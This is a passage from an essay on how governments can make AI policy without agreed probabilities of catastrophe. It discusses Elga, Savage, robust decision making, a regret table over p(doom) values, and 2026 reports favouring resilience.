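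The philosopher Adam Elga defends the opposite view in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He imagines someone who hears about two bets on the same event and is then offered them one right after the other. The first bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

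If the event has probability *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and the second is worth 25*p* − 10. The first is favourable when *p* is below 60%, and the second when *p* is above 40%. Anyone who assigns the event a single probability will therefore want at least one of the bets. Suppose instead that a person's credence ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. If they refuse every bet that might be unfavourable, they turn down both and give up the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed.

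One repair is to plan both bets at the start and keep to the plan. Elga objects that when the second bet is offered, someone who refused the first has the same money and beliefs as someone who never heard about the first bet, so it would be strange if only one of them had to accept the second. Defenders of ranges can reply that people often have reason to finish a plan they have begun.

Governments face a similar problem with AI. A government might refuse to pay for safety research because the risk may be negligible, then refuse to speed up useful AI because the risk may be large. It could end up worse off than if it had done both. Elga's argument is a good reason to consider such decisions together, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI supports one number. Joyce is right about what people know, but someone who has to choose may still need to settle on a number.

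A range can be enough for some choices, since a cheap programme may be worthwhile at every probability in the range and a very expensive one at none. It doesn't settle the choice when a programme is worthwhile at some probabilities in the range but not others. Anyone who uses a range also has to choose its ends, and choosing 0.1% over 0.01% as an endpoint is no easier to defend than a single estimate.

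### Small worlds

Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that people whose preferences follow certain rules act as if they assigned each possibility a single probability and chose whatever was best on average. His theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and actions, with the result of each action in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three actions, there are only six results to compare, such as a six-egg omelette or five ruined eggs.

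Savage called a simplified situation like this a "small world" and recommended his method only for small worlds. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it absurd to take the first to its extreme, which would mean considering everything that could ever happen before choosing how to live. Nobody could plan even a picnic that way, he said. But he had no general rule for deciding when a world was small enough.

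Critics say decisions about AI don't fit inside any small world, because people can't list discoveries they haven't made or every way governments and companies might respond. A forecaster could add a state called "something else" and give it a 20% probability, but still couldn't say what halting or continuing AI development would lead to in that state.

Almost every real decision, including whether to insure a house, is made without considering every possibility. This does little harm if the missing possibilities would affect all the options about equally, and long experience suggests that this is usually true of house insurance. With AI, one omission could change which option looks best. For example, a calculation might favour a halt because nobody considered that a halt could move the research into secret military laboratories.

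In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani recommends a way to make decisions without probabilities or a complete list of possibilities. People propose actions, criticise them, think of new ones and criticise those too, spending more time on more important decisions. They choose the action that best survives the criticism, and if several survive, they continue until only one is left. This makes it easy to add a possibility nobody had considered. But a government may have to act while several options survive. Many criticisms of a policy are also claims about what is likely, such as that other countries would ignore it.

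### Choosing without agreed odds

Robust decision making is a more formal method for people who disagree about the odds. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to see how it performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the policy to protect against those failures, and test it again. The result is a set of policies that do acceptably well in many futures, with a description of the conditions under which each one fails. Planners have used the method for the Colorado River, whose future flow depends on a climate nobody can forecast exactly.

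A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* argues that critics should compare explicit probabilities with this method, and that decision-makers may not need exact figures. A bill that would halve the chance of a disaster does so whether that chance started at 27.45% or somewhere else. This is true, but the bill is worth more when the starting risk is higher. Halving a 27% risk removes 13.5 percentage points, while halving a 0.01% risk removes 0.005.

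Regret offers a way to compare policies without choosing a probability. It is the loss under a policy minus the loss under the policy that would have been best. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and let p(doom) be the risk if nobody takes precautions. A government can carry on at no cost, pay 10 units for safeguards that remove 60% of the risk, or pay 100 units for a halt that removes 90%. With safeguards and a p(doom) of 5%, for example, the expected loss is 10 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 1,000, or 30. The table gives each policy's expected loss, with its regret in brackets.

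| Policy | p(doom) 0.1% | p(doom) 5% | p(doom) 50% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 (0) | 50 (20) | 500 (350) | 350 |
| Safeguards | 10.4 (9.4) | 30 (0) | 210 (60) | 60 |
| Halt | 100.1 (99.1) | 105 (75) | 150 (0) | 99.1 |

Safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, although they are the best policy in only one column. People whose estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of 500 could all accept them as a compromise. But the choice of rule matters. Someone who compared only the largest expected loss in each row would choose the halt, because 150 is less than 210 or 500.

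The method still depends on judgements of likelihood, because somebody had to decide that 0.1% and 50% belonged in the table. If the table included a p(doom) above about 63%, the halt would have the smallest worst regret, and if its highest value were 1%, carrying on would. The rule also gives the 50% column the same influence whether one expert in two believes that estimate or one in a thousand does. A person who was 99% sure that the 0.1% column was right, and gave the 50% column the remaining 1%, would expect to lose about 6 units by carrying on and about 12 with safeguards.

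The result depends just as much on how well the safeguards work. If they removed less than about 52% of the risk, the halt would again have the smallest worst regret. Water planners can estimate such effects with models of rivers and reservoirs checked against past measurements. Nobody has a tested model of how a policy would change the risk from AI, so analysts using robust decision making there would be testing policies against their own assumptions.

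### Advice to governments in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, recommends similar reasoning for AI. It advises governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date for AGI. The researchers point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also note that officials can learn little from a forecast of 20% about whether a given policy would change that figure, so they want forecasters to answer conditional questions.

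They mainly recommend prioritizing investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some entirely different technology. These include experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track their progress. The timing of other policies should depend on different signals. Officials should tighten security when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for companies to sell the model. They should support research continuously, and help workers when effects on jobs become visible. Since unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to set up, governments need to build them before those effects appear.

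Sarma and colleagues consider the common argument that preparing too little for AGI would do more harm than preparing too much. Evaluation laboratories and trained staff would still be useful if AGI came late. But they warn that this reasoning, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules may protect large companies from new competitors and deter people from attempting inventions, a loss nobody can measure. They therefore recommend a level of precaution between none and the maximum.

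The researchers also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones without much change in policy. A response that isn't automatic leaves room for judgement, but it also lets officials explain away each warning. The researchers acknowledge that some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, in which case many of the preparations wouldn't be ready.

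Their approach still uses rough probabilities. They tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", so someone has to decide which are plausible. They also say security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Judging plausibility is easier than agreeing on a p(doom), because planners only have to decide whether a scenario is likely enough to prepare for.

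Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that national AI strategy should have risk management and resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as core parts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They think that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, see the power and ignore the obstacles. Others see the obstacles and want to keep existing institutions as they are. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, and the three have founded a research organisation to develop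 that view.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain what resilience would involve. Hospitals, schools and power companies would use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, and governments would pay people who report security flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. The alternative is to prevent most people from getting dangerous AI, as treaties do with nuclear weapons. They think this would fail, because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, while the techniques for building AI are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

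This advice seems to avoid the argument over p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that governments should choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether the policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The commenter also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" existential risk. That is a judgement about how likely the same unprecedented event is, and Hickman asks how much they think the risk would increase.

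Their preference for resilience also rests on other forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call the outcome they expect a median and decline to attach probabilities, but calling it a median implies that they think the future is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and say that their "worldview and priors about AI progress" inform their research. They are testing part of that worldview by asking AI agents to do open-ended research, and in the first results expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, it will be harder to argue that human institutions will set the pace.

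Resilience is a good choice against people who misuse AI, because defenders can use the same tools as attackers and have often done so successfully. It is much less certain to work against the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a superintelligence that could find a way around every defence. Suppose the safeguards in the regret table are resilience measures, which remove 60% of the risk if they work and none if a superintelligence defeats them. A government would have to be about 87% sure that they would work for the expected reduction in risk to reach the necessary 52%.
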